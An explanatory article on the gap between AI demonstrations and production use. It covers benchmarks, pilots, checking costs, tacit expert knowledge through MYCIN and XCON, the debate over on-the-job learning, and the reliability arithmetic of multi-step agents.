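# Domain expertise and the gap between AI demonstrations and real-world use

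## From demonstration to everyday use

The gap between AI demonstrations and real-world use is the delay between when a system first performs a specialised task in public and when an industry relies on it for that task. The delay has lasted years, and in some cases decades, in fields as different as driving, translation, medicine and film production. Engineers and economists disagree about its causes. Their disagreement matters because anyone who plans a career or a law around a new AI ability has to guess when it will reach ordinary work.

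General weakness in AI models does not explain the gap between demonstrations and everyday use. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with the company's model, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was then the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several checking programs. Claude is a general model, trained on broad data and used for many tasks. Models of this kind also drive agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools or a robot body.

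### One task, five stages

People mean different things when they say a system "works", so it helps to follow one task from start to finish. Suppose a software company offers a claims-processing system to an insurer that receives 1,000 home-insurance claims a week. The system reads each claim form and its attachments, picks out what happened, when and at what cost, and recommends that the insurer pay, refuse or look more closely.

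A *demonstration* shows what a system can do, using inputs or outputs its makers have chosen. Suppose a software salesman opens five claims on a screen in an insurer's boardroom. Each is a typed form with a clear photograph of a burst pipe, and the system handles all five in under a minute. The insurer now knows that the system can read a claim, but knows almost nothing about how often it will succeed.

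A *benchmark* measures how often a system gets the right answer on a fixed set of cases. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. The insurer tests the system on 1,000 old claims from its archive, and the system agrees with the adjusters' decisions on 940, a score of 94%. But clerks tidied those files before archiving them, so the test cases are cleaner than the claims that arrive in the post, and nobody knows whether the system or the adjuster was wrong in the 60 disagreements. Public benchmarks have a further problem. A model's training data may have included the test questions, in which case its score reflects memory as well as skill, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence produced with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries.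 The report uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general pattern of good results in controlled tests and poorer ones in real conditions.

The next step is a *pilot*, a limited trial inside a real organisation. One office uses the system for eight weeks on small claims, and an adjuster approves each recommendation before any money moves. The office receives handwritten material, photographs taken sideways, and an envelope with two claims in it. The insurer also has to account for the *checking cost*, the time and money people spend finding and repairing a system's errors. Suppose an adjuster needs eight minutes to read a claim from scratch and six to check the system's reading. Across 1,000 claims a week, the system saves about 33 hours, but redoing 60 bad ones takes eight hours, which leaves a saving of about 25. The insurer can now decide whether that saving is worth the price of the software,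 which it could not have worked out from the 94%.

*Production use* is routine use on whatever work arrives, where failures have consequences for someone. If the 94% holds up, the system now makes 60 wrong recommendations a week, and nobody knows beforehand which 60. An overpayment costs the insurer money, and a wrong refusal leaves a family to pay for its own ceiling. Such errors can also take a long time to surface. One of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed runs agents that help clinicians get insurance approval for treatment. The agents look up the coverage, review the medical necessity and identify the risks, always in that order. The team learns of mistakes only later, through financial losses or patients whose approvals come late. In programming, by contrast, code that fails to compile or to pass its tests shows the fault at once.

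Organisations still have no settled way to decide whether a pilot is ready for production. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes that they set minimum thresholds for consistency and safety, much as aircraft need certification before they enter service.

*Adoption*, finally, is the share of firms or tasks in an industry that use a technology routinely. If the invented insurer ran every claim through its system while 19 in 20 insurers did not use one routinely, the system would be in production use but adoption would be 5%. Headlines often confuse production use with adoption, and survey figures vary as a result. *DEMM-Bench* (2026) collects published estimates of how far agents have moved into production and finds 11% from Deloitte, 24% from Forrester and 57.3% from LangChain. LangChain makes software for building agents, so its respondents are presumably mostly people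 who already build them. The percentages have different denominators, so none of them can be treated as the single rate of adoption.

### Why an honest demonstration can mislead

Nobody has to lie for a demonstration to look better than the system behind it.

Makers of demonstrations pick the best outputs. The salesman runs the burst-pipe claim several times the night before and keeps the clearest summary. A system that succeeds on one attempt in five has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts, so a patient team can nearly always find something impressive to show. The output is real, but the audience sees one success and no failures, and cannot tell a system that succeeds 20% of the time from one that succeeds 95% of the time unless somebody mentions the number of attempts.

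Makers also choose the inputs for a demonstration, often without realizing it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for engineers, says that a typical prototype gets well-formed inputs, tools that respond, and a patient person ready to restart the process. Production lacks these conditions. Real work also has a *long tail* of situations that are each rare but together common, and a boardroom demonstration leaves them out. Bengio and colleagues give examples from the systems of 2025 and before. A pop-up advertisement could derail an agent halfway through a task on a website. In one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia, so a demonstration using American questions would have greatly overstated their accuracy on Ethiopian ones. Those scores are out of date for newer models, but presenters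 still choose which questions the audience sees.

A demonstration may not disclose human help. At a Tesla event in 2024, the company's Optimus robots served drinks and played rock, paper, scissors with guests. Fortune (2025) reports that people were apparently controlling some of the robots remotely, which Tesla did not advertise, though a guest who talked to one of them heard that a human was assisting it. Systems in everyday use can also have human help that customers don't see. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that driverless taxis have remote staff behind them, and that the industry had not removed the person but "moved them to somewhere where you can't see them". He added that he had no inside knowledge of how Waymo, the leading operator, runs its service. Human help is not wrong in itself, and of 60 deployed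 agents in the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% ran for ten steps or fewer before a person stepped in. But a firm in production has to pay that person, and a demonstration does not account for those wages.

Failures in a demonstration also do no harm. If the system misreads a claim in the boardroom, the salesman can open another. Karpathy thinks the gap between demonstration and product is widest where a failure can do great harm. He includes serious software in that class along with driving, since one mistake in code that many people depend on can expose millions of personal records, but he leaves out casual programming. Where a bad result does little harm and is easy to spot, a demonstration may be a fair preview of the product.

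Karpathy calls himself "extremely unimpressed" by demonstrations. He considers those prepared for the viewer the worst, and those the viewer can try somewhat better. This ranking makes sense because when viewers bring their own claims, the maker no longer chooses the inputs and loses most of the control over which outputs they see. But viewers still cannot see whether a remote operator is involved, and they lose nothing when the answer is wrong.

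### What experts contribute

*Domain expertise* is the knowledge that lets practitioners of a field specify, carry out and judge its work. Some of it is taught through manuals and training courses. Some is *tacit knowledge*, which people use but cannot fully put into words, like an insurance adjuster's feeling that something is slightly wrong with a claim. When a firm gives a task to an AI system, it still needs expertise for three jobs, even if the system does all the reading.

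Someone has to specify what the system should do. An instruction such as "read the claim" leaves open whether the system should flag possible fraud or only missing documents, and whether a quick wrong payment is worse than a slow correct one. A claims manager can answer these questions but may never have had to before. Firms that build AI products find this hard too. In a survey of 27 of them, *AlphaEval* (2026) found that about a quarter had no explicit criteria for evaluating their systems and that 63% had low confidence that a model update improved the product. In regulated fields, two of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed spent months collecting and labelling examples before they had anything to test against.

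A system also needs context. An adjuster knows that the river flooded on the 14th, that one local builder pads his estimates, and that the policy wording changed in March, none of which is on the claim form. A system without those facts can reason well and still recommend the wrong thing. The explanations below disagree on whether the remedy is a better model or better-kept records. Context also varies from customer to customer. One team in the study by Pan and colleagues builds voice agents for clients that each have their own tools and local way of talking, which makes a standard benchmark unworkable.

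Someone must then judge the result. A fluent summary that misses an exclusion clause looks correct to a layperson, and Bengio and colleagues warn that people trust wrong outputs when the wording is confident. Expert judgement and test scores differ even in software, where automatic tests exist. *DEMM-Bench* cites a 2026 study in which David Rein had software project maintainers review 296 AI-written code changes. They accepted the changes at a rate about 24 percentage points below the AI systems' scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark that runs automatic tests on code, so they evidently wanted more from a change than passing the tests.

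A good demonstration requires little domain expertise, because its makers usually pick a task that any viewer can understand, with a result that will impress them.

### Will the lag last?

The *International AI Safety Report* states that commercial deployment often lags behind improvements in capability, and the delay differs greatly between sectors. Software developers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of their release. In healthcare, systems that match human accuracy at diagnosis in research settings often need three to five more years for regulatory approval, integration into clinical work and physician training. Small and medium-sized firms, which employ 60% of the world's workers, lack technical staff and computing equipment and cannot afford the integration costs. The report also mentions export controls on advanced chips and rules that differ from country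 to country.

The contrast between coding and medicine has more than one possible explanation. Programmers can check much of an assistant's work in seconds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* attributes the spread of coding assistants to their role in helping a person who remains in charge, so that imperfect reliability does less harm. Doctors also remain in charge, yet medicine has been slow to adopt AI, which suggests that regulation and routine play a part. But "human accuracy in research settings" is itself a benchmark result, and some of those three to five years may go to finding out whether that accuracy holds up in hospitals.

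Experts disagree about whether the lag will shrink. Some expect firms to move quickly once they see concrete productivity gains and watch competitors benefit, as happened with coding tools. Others think organisations and regulators will take years to adapt however good the technology gets. Bengio and colleagues leave the question open but point out that governments face a risk either way. Rules written for rapid deployment may come too early, and rules that assume slow deployment may prove too weak. Their evidence stops before December 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, which strengthens the case for fast adoption but doesn't change the argument that institutions adapt slowly.

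People explain the gap in four ways, and more than one explanation can fit a single industry. The first is that much of what expert practitioners know has never been written down or recorded as data, so systems have no source to learn it from. The second is reliability, meaning how consistently a system succeeds across all the cases it meets, including rare ones. On this view, getting from usually right to dependable takes far longer than getting to usually right, especially in tasks with many steps, each of which can fail. The third is that the speed of adoption depends on organisations, because a firm must invest in new processes, training, data and equipment before even a working system pays off. The fourth, which is as much a forecast as an explanation, is that general models will soon acquire the expertise that specialised systems lacked, and the gap will close much faster than it did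 in the past.

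## The view that unwritten expert knowledge is the bottleneck

The idea that AI systems stall because they lack knowledge nobody has written down draws on philosophy and economics. Engineers ran into the problem in the 1970s, when they tried to put experts' knowledge into software.

### What experts know and cannot tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, based *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) on the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was that most people can pick a friend's face out of a crowd of thousands, but few can say how they recognize it. In an earlier book, he worked out a formula for how sharply a cyclist must turn to stay upright, given the bicycle's lean and the square of its speed, but nobody learns to ride from it.

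The economist Friedrich Hayek described a different kind of knowledge in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an argument against central planning. He called it "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper who makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty could easily put that knowledge into words, but such facts are scattered among thousands of people and go stale within days, so nobody collects them. An insurance adjuster is using Hayek's kind of knowledge when she knows that one local builder pads his estimates, and Polanyi's kind when she feels that something is slightly wrong with a claim.

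Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, studied physicists in the 1970s who were trying to copy a new type of laser. None of the laboratories he followed succeeded from published articles alone, and those that did succeed had been in touch with people who already had a working one. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) he divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. People could write down *relational* tacit knowledge but don't, because they keep secrets or fail to realise what the other person is missing. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is bodily, like a cyclist's balance, and a learner can't use a description of it even if scientists can supply one. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community and changes as the community does. Riding a bicycle through traffic takes this third kind, because the safe move depends on what drivers in that city expect. Collins thought machines could in principle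 have the first two kinds, but that nobody knew how to build one that acquires the third, which people pick up by living among others who have it.

David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, brought the idea into the study of automation in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). A programmer has to state the steps of a task before a computer can follow them, so tasks whose steps nobody can state had been hard to automate, including many that any adult finds easy. Autor named two ways round the paradox. Firms can simplify the environment until the machine needs less judgement, as in warehouses where robots carry whole shelves across an orderly floor to human workers, who pick out the items. Or, instead of stating the rules, engineers can collect many examples with the right answers attached and have a program find the pattern. Autor cautioned that such programs might be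 right on average and still miss the exceptions that matter most.

That second route has since gone much further than he described. Software now recognises faces, Polanyi's own example, without anyone having explained how people do it. So the fact that experts can't put their knowledge into words doesn't by itself keep machines from acquiring it. Whether the experts' work leaves records to train on seems to matter more, and much of the work that Hayek and Collins described leaves none.

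### Writing the rules by hand

Before computers could learn well from examples, engineers tried to get experts to state their rules. They built *expert systems*, programs that store if-then rules from specialists in a knowledge base and use an inference engine to apply them to each case. The best-documented early example is MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. It held about 450 rules, plus about 1,000 facts in tables.

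*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) mentions one clue that the program used: headache and other neurological symptoms for a week before admission point towards tuberculous meningitis. The rule would be roughly "*if* the patient has meningitis *and* the symptoms began a week or more before admission, *then* there is some evidence of tuberculosis." MYCIN's engine worked backwards from its goal, a method called backward chaining. To decide which organisms to treat, it gathered the rules whose conclusions were relevant to that decision and checked their conditions. If it lacked a fact, such as how long the headache had lasted, it looked for other rules that could supply it, and if there were none, it prompted the doctor at the terminal. The team could add a rule without changing the engine.

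Each rule also carried a number for the strength of its evidence. Two supporting rules with strengths *a* and *b* combined to *a* + *b*(1 − *a*), so two hints of 0.1 each gave 0.19. The program ignored anything at or below 0.2, so those two hints alone would not put an organism on the list. The specialists had to supply these numbers and found it hard. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the project team's book, it would have been better to record separately how likely a disease was and how dangerous it would be to miss it, but the doctors were unwilling or unable to be that precise. The team settled for one number that mixed the two, and found that four or five grades of it were enough.

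MYCIN needed rules even for obvious facts. It had a rule that male patients are not pregnant, without which it could ask pointless questions. But that rule did not catch every absurd input. When John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, mischievously entered a male patient whose sample came from amniotic fluid, MYCIN accepted it.

Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist who had done most to promote expert systems, called acquiring knowledge their bottleneck. The MYCIN team agreed. Doctors found it much easier to criticise a rule that had gone wrong on a particular patient than to state general principles, so the rules grew slowly, case by case. The team had no method for reconciling specialists who thought in different concepts, so it appointed a "czar" to keep the rules consistent. It tried to do without the "knowledge engineer", who interviewed the doctors and turned their answers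 into rules, but mostly failed. Experts in more complex fields also seemed to have less time. The team considered having a program read medical journals, but preparing the articles for it looked like as much work as writing the rules.

The finished rules linked signs to conclusions but still left out the reasons in between, so they could not be used to teach medical students, as the team had assumed they could. When people asked why the rules had never been published, the answer was that publishing them would not be a service to doctors.

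### MYCIN against the specialists

MYCIN's rules performed well, even if they were incomplete. Yu and colleagues had a physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods pick ten difficult meningitis cases from hospital records. They gave the same written summaries to MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. With the treatment each patient had actually received, this made ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all 100 prescriptions in random order and a uniform format. They didn't know who had written which, or that one prescriber was a computer program.

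| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases where at least five of eight raters accepted the treatment (out of 10) | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty member | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment the patients received | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Average of the five faculty members | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
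| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it led the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, on just ten patients. The significance test showed that the ten prescribers differed from one another, but it did not show that MYCIN beat the faculty. The team later made the more modest claim that outside experts disagreed with MYCIN no more often than with the Stanford specialists. The outside experts also disagreed a good deal with one another. In one case, four raters would have given penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, and the other four rejected its prescription because they wanted to add a second drug.

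MYCIN worked from a summary of the case, which matters for the argument about unwritten knowledge. A doctor had already examined the patient, noticed the purple spots on the skin and thought them worth writing down. The evaluation therefore covered reasoning from recorded facts but left out the skill of noticing them. Yu and colleagues partly answer this objection by saying that the program would have recommended treatment for the same infection without the spots, based on the patient's age and spinal fluid.

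MYCIN was never used to treat patients on a ward. The team had planned to test it there, but had stopped work on the infectious-disease rules by 1978. *Major Lessons from This Work* gives several reasons. A consultation meant typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, and doctors preferred to phone a specialist. They couldn't enter a key fact until the program prompted them for it, and some of the answers were already stored on other computers in the same building. The program ran only on the kind of machine found in computer science laboratories, and nobody on the team wanted to rewrite it for hospitals. Doctors were legally responsible for the prescription and wanted reasons for the advice, which the rules could only partly explain. After the first three years, only the AI side of the work found funding. The team had believed that a real medical need and a high-performing program would be enough,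 and in hindsight called this "naive".

Missing tacit knowledge explains little of why hospitals didn't use MYCIN. The program did cover too few infections to be useful to doctors, partly because its rules had to be extracted by hand. But even with perfect rules, doctors would have had to type in patient data, the program would not have been connected to hospital systems, and liability would have remained a problem. MYCIN shows that experts' judgement in a narrow field can be turned into rules that match the experts on written cases, though at great expense.

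### XCON and the cost of keeping up

XCON, first called R1, did reach production use. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold its VAX computers in many combinations of parts, and someone had to check that each order was complete and work out how the parts would fit together. DEC tried and failed to write an ordinary program for this, then turned to John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, whose rule-based system went into service in 1981. Middlesex University's lecture notes *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* report that by 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was estimated to save DEC $25 million a year. Some other estimates of the saving are higher.

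XCON had 772 rules in 1980. Soloway (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that it had grown to 6,200 over seven years and that about half of them changed every year. That is roughly 60 changes a week. The system still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to alter, so DEC developed a new rule language and began writing a successor in it. Wright (1993) calls the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid the most serious drawback to emerge after deployment, and cites DEC's estimate that 40–50% of the product knowledge changed each year.

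DEC had to pay every year to update XCON's information about which board fits in which cabinet. Polanyi's paradox doesn't explain this, because such facts are easy to state. They are Hayek's sort of knowledge, true at one time and in one place. A technician who assembles computers learns a new product line on the job, but XCON needed a staff to learn it and update the program.

The cost did not put other companies off at first. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, from the late 1980s, reported that the chemicals company Du Pont had 200 such systems running and expected 2,000 by 1990, and that IBM had 50 and expected that number to double every year. Enthusiasm cooled soon after, partly because of upkeep.

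### Learning on the job

Large language models removed much of the old bottleneck because they learn specialist knowledge from text, so nobody has to type in the rules. The remaining argument is about what happens after training. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this case in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (June 2025). He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, pick clips to post and help him write essays, and he scored them five out of ten on these jobs. His main objection was that the models did not get better with practice. His human editors had improved enormously by noticing small things about what he and his audience liked, whereas a model could improve only within a session and lost those gains when it ended.

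He compared it to teaching the saxophone by letter. A student tries once and makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. However much the teacher improved the notes, they would not produce a saxophonist, just as knowing Polanyi's formula for balancing a bicycle would not teach someone to ride.

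In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Patel turned this into a point about cost. A biologist had told him that part of her work was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thought they were both right. Someone could train a model on the way this laboratory prepares its slides, but would have to do it again for the next laboratory and the next small task, and few of these tasks are worth their own training run. Patel claims that most jobs consist largely of tasks like these, whereas Autor's second route works for tasks that come in bulk.

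Patel also thinks the AI companies' spending shows that they don't expect models to learn on the job soon. The companies were paying for practice environments in which models rehearse using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel, which would be a waste if models were about to learn such things at work. One objection is that it is cheaper to teach a skill once, centrally, than in every office. Patel accepts this for common tools, but not for skills specific to one company.

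Patel takes firms' slow adoption of AI as evidence that the models lack the abilities of skilled workers. He dismisses the common explanation, that new technology always takes time to spread, as "cope" for what the models can't do. He borrows an argument from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes that skilled immigrants fit into an economy almost at once, so a machine with the same abilities should too. It should even be easier to take on than a person, since it could read a firm's entire message history in minutes, and a firm could copy a proven one instead of taking a risk on a new hire.

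MYCIN is a problem for this argument because it matched the specialists and nobody used it. Patel could answer that it matched them on only one judgement, and that a human colleague would also have fetched the laboratory results. That seems a good answer, but it stretches "ability" to cover everything a new employee does to fit in, so that almost any obstacle to adoption counts as a missing ability. The argument also doesn't identify which ability is missing, because firms would be just as slow to hire a system that learned quickly but made a serious mistake every week.

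Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of the June essay but argued in a comment that, for most useful work, something other than an inability to learn on the job was holding models back. He thought that some extra training on Patel's own examples would probably fix the podcast tasks, and that nobody had yet turned this into an easy-to-use product. He also saw the difference between human and machine learning as one of degree, with models worse at telling whether they had done well and needing more examples to improve. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Another commenter, who had worked on the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, gave even odds that this would happen by the end of 2028.

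### Notes in place of experience

The practical reply to Patel is that an agent that can look things up doesn't have to learn as people do. Nathan Lambert argued in his newsletter Interconnects that Patel had described "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". A model given every past post, tagged by topic and by how many people read it, should make useful suggestions without any change to the model. Zvi Mowshowitz, another newsletter writer, made a related point in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*: once he has worked out how to make AI do something, the work is done, whereas a firm that trains an employee has to start again when she leaves.

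*Empowering Real-World* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agents built for industry, describes several ways to give agents expert knowledge. In the simplest, the agent searches an outside store of documents and gives the model what it finds. According to the survey, such agents "have not learned the knowledge" and can do no better than the documents and the search allow. More ambitious systems write their own notes. Reflexion has the agent record what went wrong after a failed attempt and consult that record on the next. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, saves each piece of code that worked and reuses it. Engineers can also train the model further on a field's own material, which comes closest to learning, but the survey describes the results as often hard to control and interpret.

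Notes ought to work well for the kind of knowledge Hayek described and the kind Collins called relational. If an adjuster has recorded that the builder pads his estimates, the agent can look it up. Often no adjuster has seen a reason to record it, and some firms now pay specialists to write such things down. Notes should work less well for an editor's taste. Patel gives a small example from programming, where one would expect written summaries to work best. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, condenses a long session into a summary when it runs out of room. He found that it would often undo an improvement the two of them had worked hard for, because the summary left out the reason for it.

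An agent that writes notes all day soon has thousands, some out of date and some contradicting others, which also brings back DEC's problem. Somebody has to decide which notes are still true, and at DEC that job grew along with the rules. Tang and colleagues list separating useful memories from noisy information as an unsolved bottleneck, and mention one system that lets people delete irrelevant memories by hand.

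The evidence on how far notes can replace experience is mostly indirect. Reflexion and Voyager improve with practice, but an agent in Minecraft sees at once when its code fails, so it knows what to write down. An editor may never learn why a clip did badly. The fairest test so far may be the experiments that the podcaster Robert Wiblin (2026) describes, including a real shop and a real café where AI managers handle staff, suppliers and government paperwork on their own. As of July 2026 he judged that models still struggled with complex real-world tasks, and he counted the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest open questions in forecasting AI. Even these experiments can't settle whether the models fail for lack of experience, because an AI manager that orders the wrong amount of milk may not know the neighbourhood, or may know it well and still get the order wrong one week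 in ten.

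## The view that reliability is the bottleneck

Some engineers think most AI systems know enough to do the job but fail too often for anyone to rely on them. Similarly, a shop manager who orders the right amount of milk nine weeks in ten evidently knows the neighbourhood, but the owner still has to check every order. A demonstration needs only one success, so on this view most of the delay goes into making failures rare enough for production use.

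### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy formed this view while working on self-driving at Tesla, and explained it in his 2025 interview with Patel. A Carnegie Mellon truck drove itself on roads in 1986. In about 2014 Karpathy, who had a friend at Waymo, rode around Palo Alto in a car that drove itself perfectly, and thought the product was close. In 2025 he still didn't consider self-driving finished.

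He calls the work in between a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. He thinks each nine takes as much work as the last, and guessed that his team got through two or three nines in five years.

If he is right, progress will look slower and slower from outside. For the insurer with 1,000 claims a week, the second nine would cut weekly failures from 100 to 10, and the third, for the same effort, would cut them from 10 to one.

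Karpathy's rule of thumb that each nine takes the same amount of work comes from one project. Later nines could take more work because engineers have to find a failure before they can fix it. To collect 30 examples of a fault that affects one claim in 1,000, they need about 30,000 claims. A company with many customers gathers rare cases faster, which may keep the work per nine constant.

Patel objected that much of the decade spent on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which general models now come with. Putting AI into a new field might then be more like moving a working driverless car to another city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy doubted that general models came with so much of this, and said that language models were still quite fallible. Even if Patel is right, a better starting point saves only the work of reaching the early nines of reliability.

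### Small errors over many steps

Reliability matters more for agents than for systems that answer one question, because an agent's errors add up over a task. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*.

| Success on each step | Success on a 20-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
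| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |
| 99.95% | 99% | 95% |

To finish 99% of 20-step tasks, the agent has to get about 99.95% of its steps right, which allows one error in 2,000 steps.

The formula assumes that nobody corrects an error, but agents often can. Suppose an agent succeeds at each step 95% of the time, detects four out of five of its mistakes, and retries those steps once with the same chance of success. It then fails only on the 1% of steps where it misses the mistake and the 0.2% where the retry also fails, so it succeeds on 98.8% of steps. Its success rate on a 20-step task rises from 36% to 79%, even though its first attempts are no better. When code comes with tests, programming agents can use them to detect their mistakes.

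Errors also cluster in certain tasks instead of occurring independently. An agent may make errors at several steps when a claim form is smudged and none when it is clean. In the extreme case, where every error falls in the same 5% of tasks, an agent with 95% success per step would complete 95% of its tasks however long they were. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests what AI agents can do on their own, describes a case in between in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

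This clustering is useful to a firm that can tell the groups apart, because the firm can give the agent the tasks it always completes and keep the others. The firm could not divide the work this way if the agent failed at random on half of all tasks. But retrying does not help with the tasks the agent always fails.

### How many trials it takes to know

A firm also has to find out how reliable a system is, and this gets expensive quickly. Suppose the insurer wants to check that its system fails on fewer than 1% of claims. If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, the chance of 300 claims in a row without a failure would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 claims without a failure give the insurer 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. This is an example of the *rule of three*: *n* trials with no failures give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If the system fails on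 one claim, the insurer needs about 475 claims instead of 300 for the same confidence.

The rule is an approximation for samples of more than about 30. By the exact calculation, a system that processed all five of the salesman's boardroom claims correctly could still be failing on up to 45% of claims.

Even if Karpathy is right that each further nine of reliability takes the same amount of engineering work, each one needs ten times as many trials to test. Showing that a failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000.

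The trials also have to resemble the real work. If one claim in 500 involves, say, a shared wall between two houses, the insurer will need 150,000 claims to see 300 of that kind, and that many claims take almost three years to arrive. If the supplier replaces the model in the meantime, the earlier results apply to a system the insurer no longer uses.

Testing cannot practically show that very dangerous failures are rare enough. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites the US aviation regulator's target of at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which would take about three billion failure-free hours to demonstrate. Aircraft engineers instead calculate the risk from the known failure rates of parts and from the backups in place, but a large language model has no comparable list of parts.

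### When an unreliable system still pays

A firm that checks the system's work may not need many nines. Suppose a task takes a person *T* minutes by hand, checking the system's output takes *C* minutes, and the system succeeds with probability *p*. When it fails, the person does the task by hand after all and spends *R* extra minutes undoing the damage. The time saved on each task is then

*pT* − *C* − (1 − *p*)*R*

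or the time saved on successes, less the time spent checking every output, less the time spent repairing failures. In the insurer's pilot, *T* was 8, *C* was 6, *p* was 0.94 and *R* was zero, because adjusters simply started the bad claims afresh. That gives about 1.5 minutes a claim, or the 25 hours a week that the insurer worked out before.

Now suppose that accuracy is 90%, and that each failure takes 20 extra minutes because someone has already written to the customer. The saving is 7.2 − 6 − 2 = −0.8 minutes a claim. At 1,000 claims a week, the insurer loses about 13 hours, or about $530 if an adjuster costs $40 an hour, and it still has to pay for the software.

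The same 90% reliability can save the insurer a lot of money on other work. Suppose it also sends 1,000 letters a week that take 15 minutes each to write. A clerk can read a draft in two minutes, and a bad draft adds five minutes. If 90% of drafts are usable, the average saving is 13.5 − 2 − 0.5 = 11 minutes a letter, or about 183 hours ($7,300) a week.

Setting the formula to zero gives the break-even accuracy, (*C* + *R*)/(*T* + *R*), which is 93% for the claims and 35% for the letters. About two-thirds of the difference comes from how quickly a person can check and repair the work, and the rest from how long the work takes by hand. A benchmark score measures neither. Firms are therefore likely to adopt AI first for work that is slow to do by hand and quick to check, which fits its early spread in programming.

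While adjusters check every claim, even a perfect system would save the insurer only two minutes per claim. To save the other six, the insurer has to stop checking, and then errors reach customers. Suppose an uncaught error costs $400. Eight minutes of an adjuster's time is worth $5.33, so using the system without checks saves money only if it fails on fewer than about 1.3% of claims. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be useful to someone who reviews its work but unacceptable on its own, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* points out.

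The formula favors the system by assuming that the checker catches every failure. A tired adjuster who has approved forty good recommendations may then approve a bad one. The insurer then pays for the checking and for some of the errors.

### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Anthropic's global study of more than 80,000 people, cited in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, found that unreliability was their most common concern about AI. Benchmarks mostly report average accuracy from a single run, but two agents with the same average can behave very differently. In the paper, Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues at Princeton tried to measure these differences.

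The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, so the team used the remaining 26. They ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail a fifth of the time, changed the format of the data, and asked each agent how confident it was in its answer.

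Over two years of releases, overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when someone reworded a request without changing its meaning. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can do a task in more ways and doesn't pick the same one each time.

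Newer models gave more accurate estimates of their own success rates, so an agent that reported 80% confidence was right closer to 80% of the time. But on GAIA they were not noticeably better than older models at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, and some of the latest were worse. If an agent were less confident about the claims it got wrong, the insurer could check only the low-confidence claims and let the rest through.

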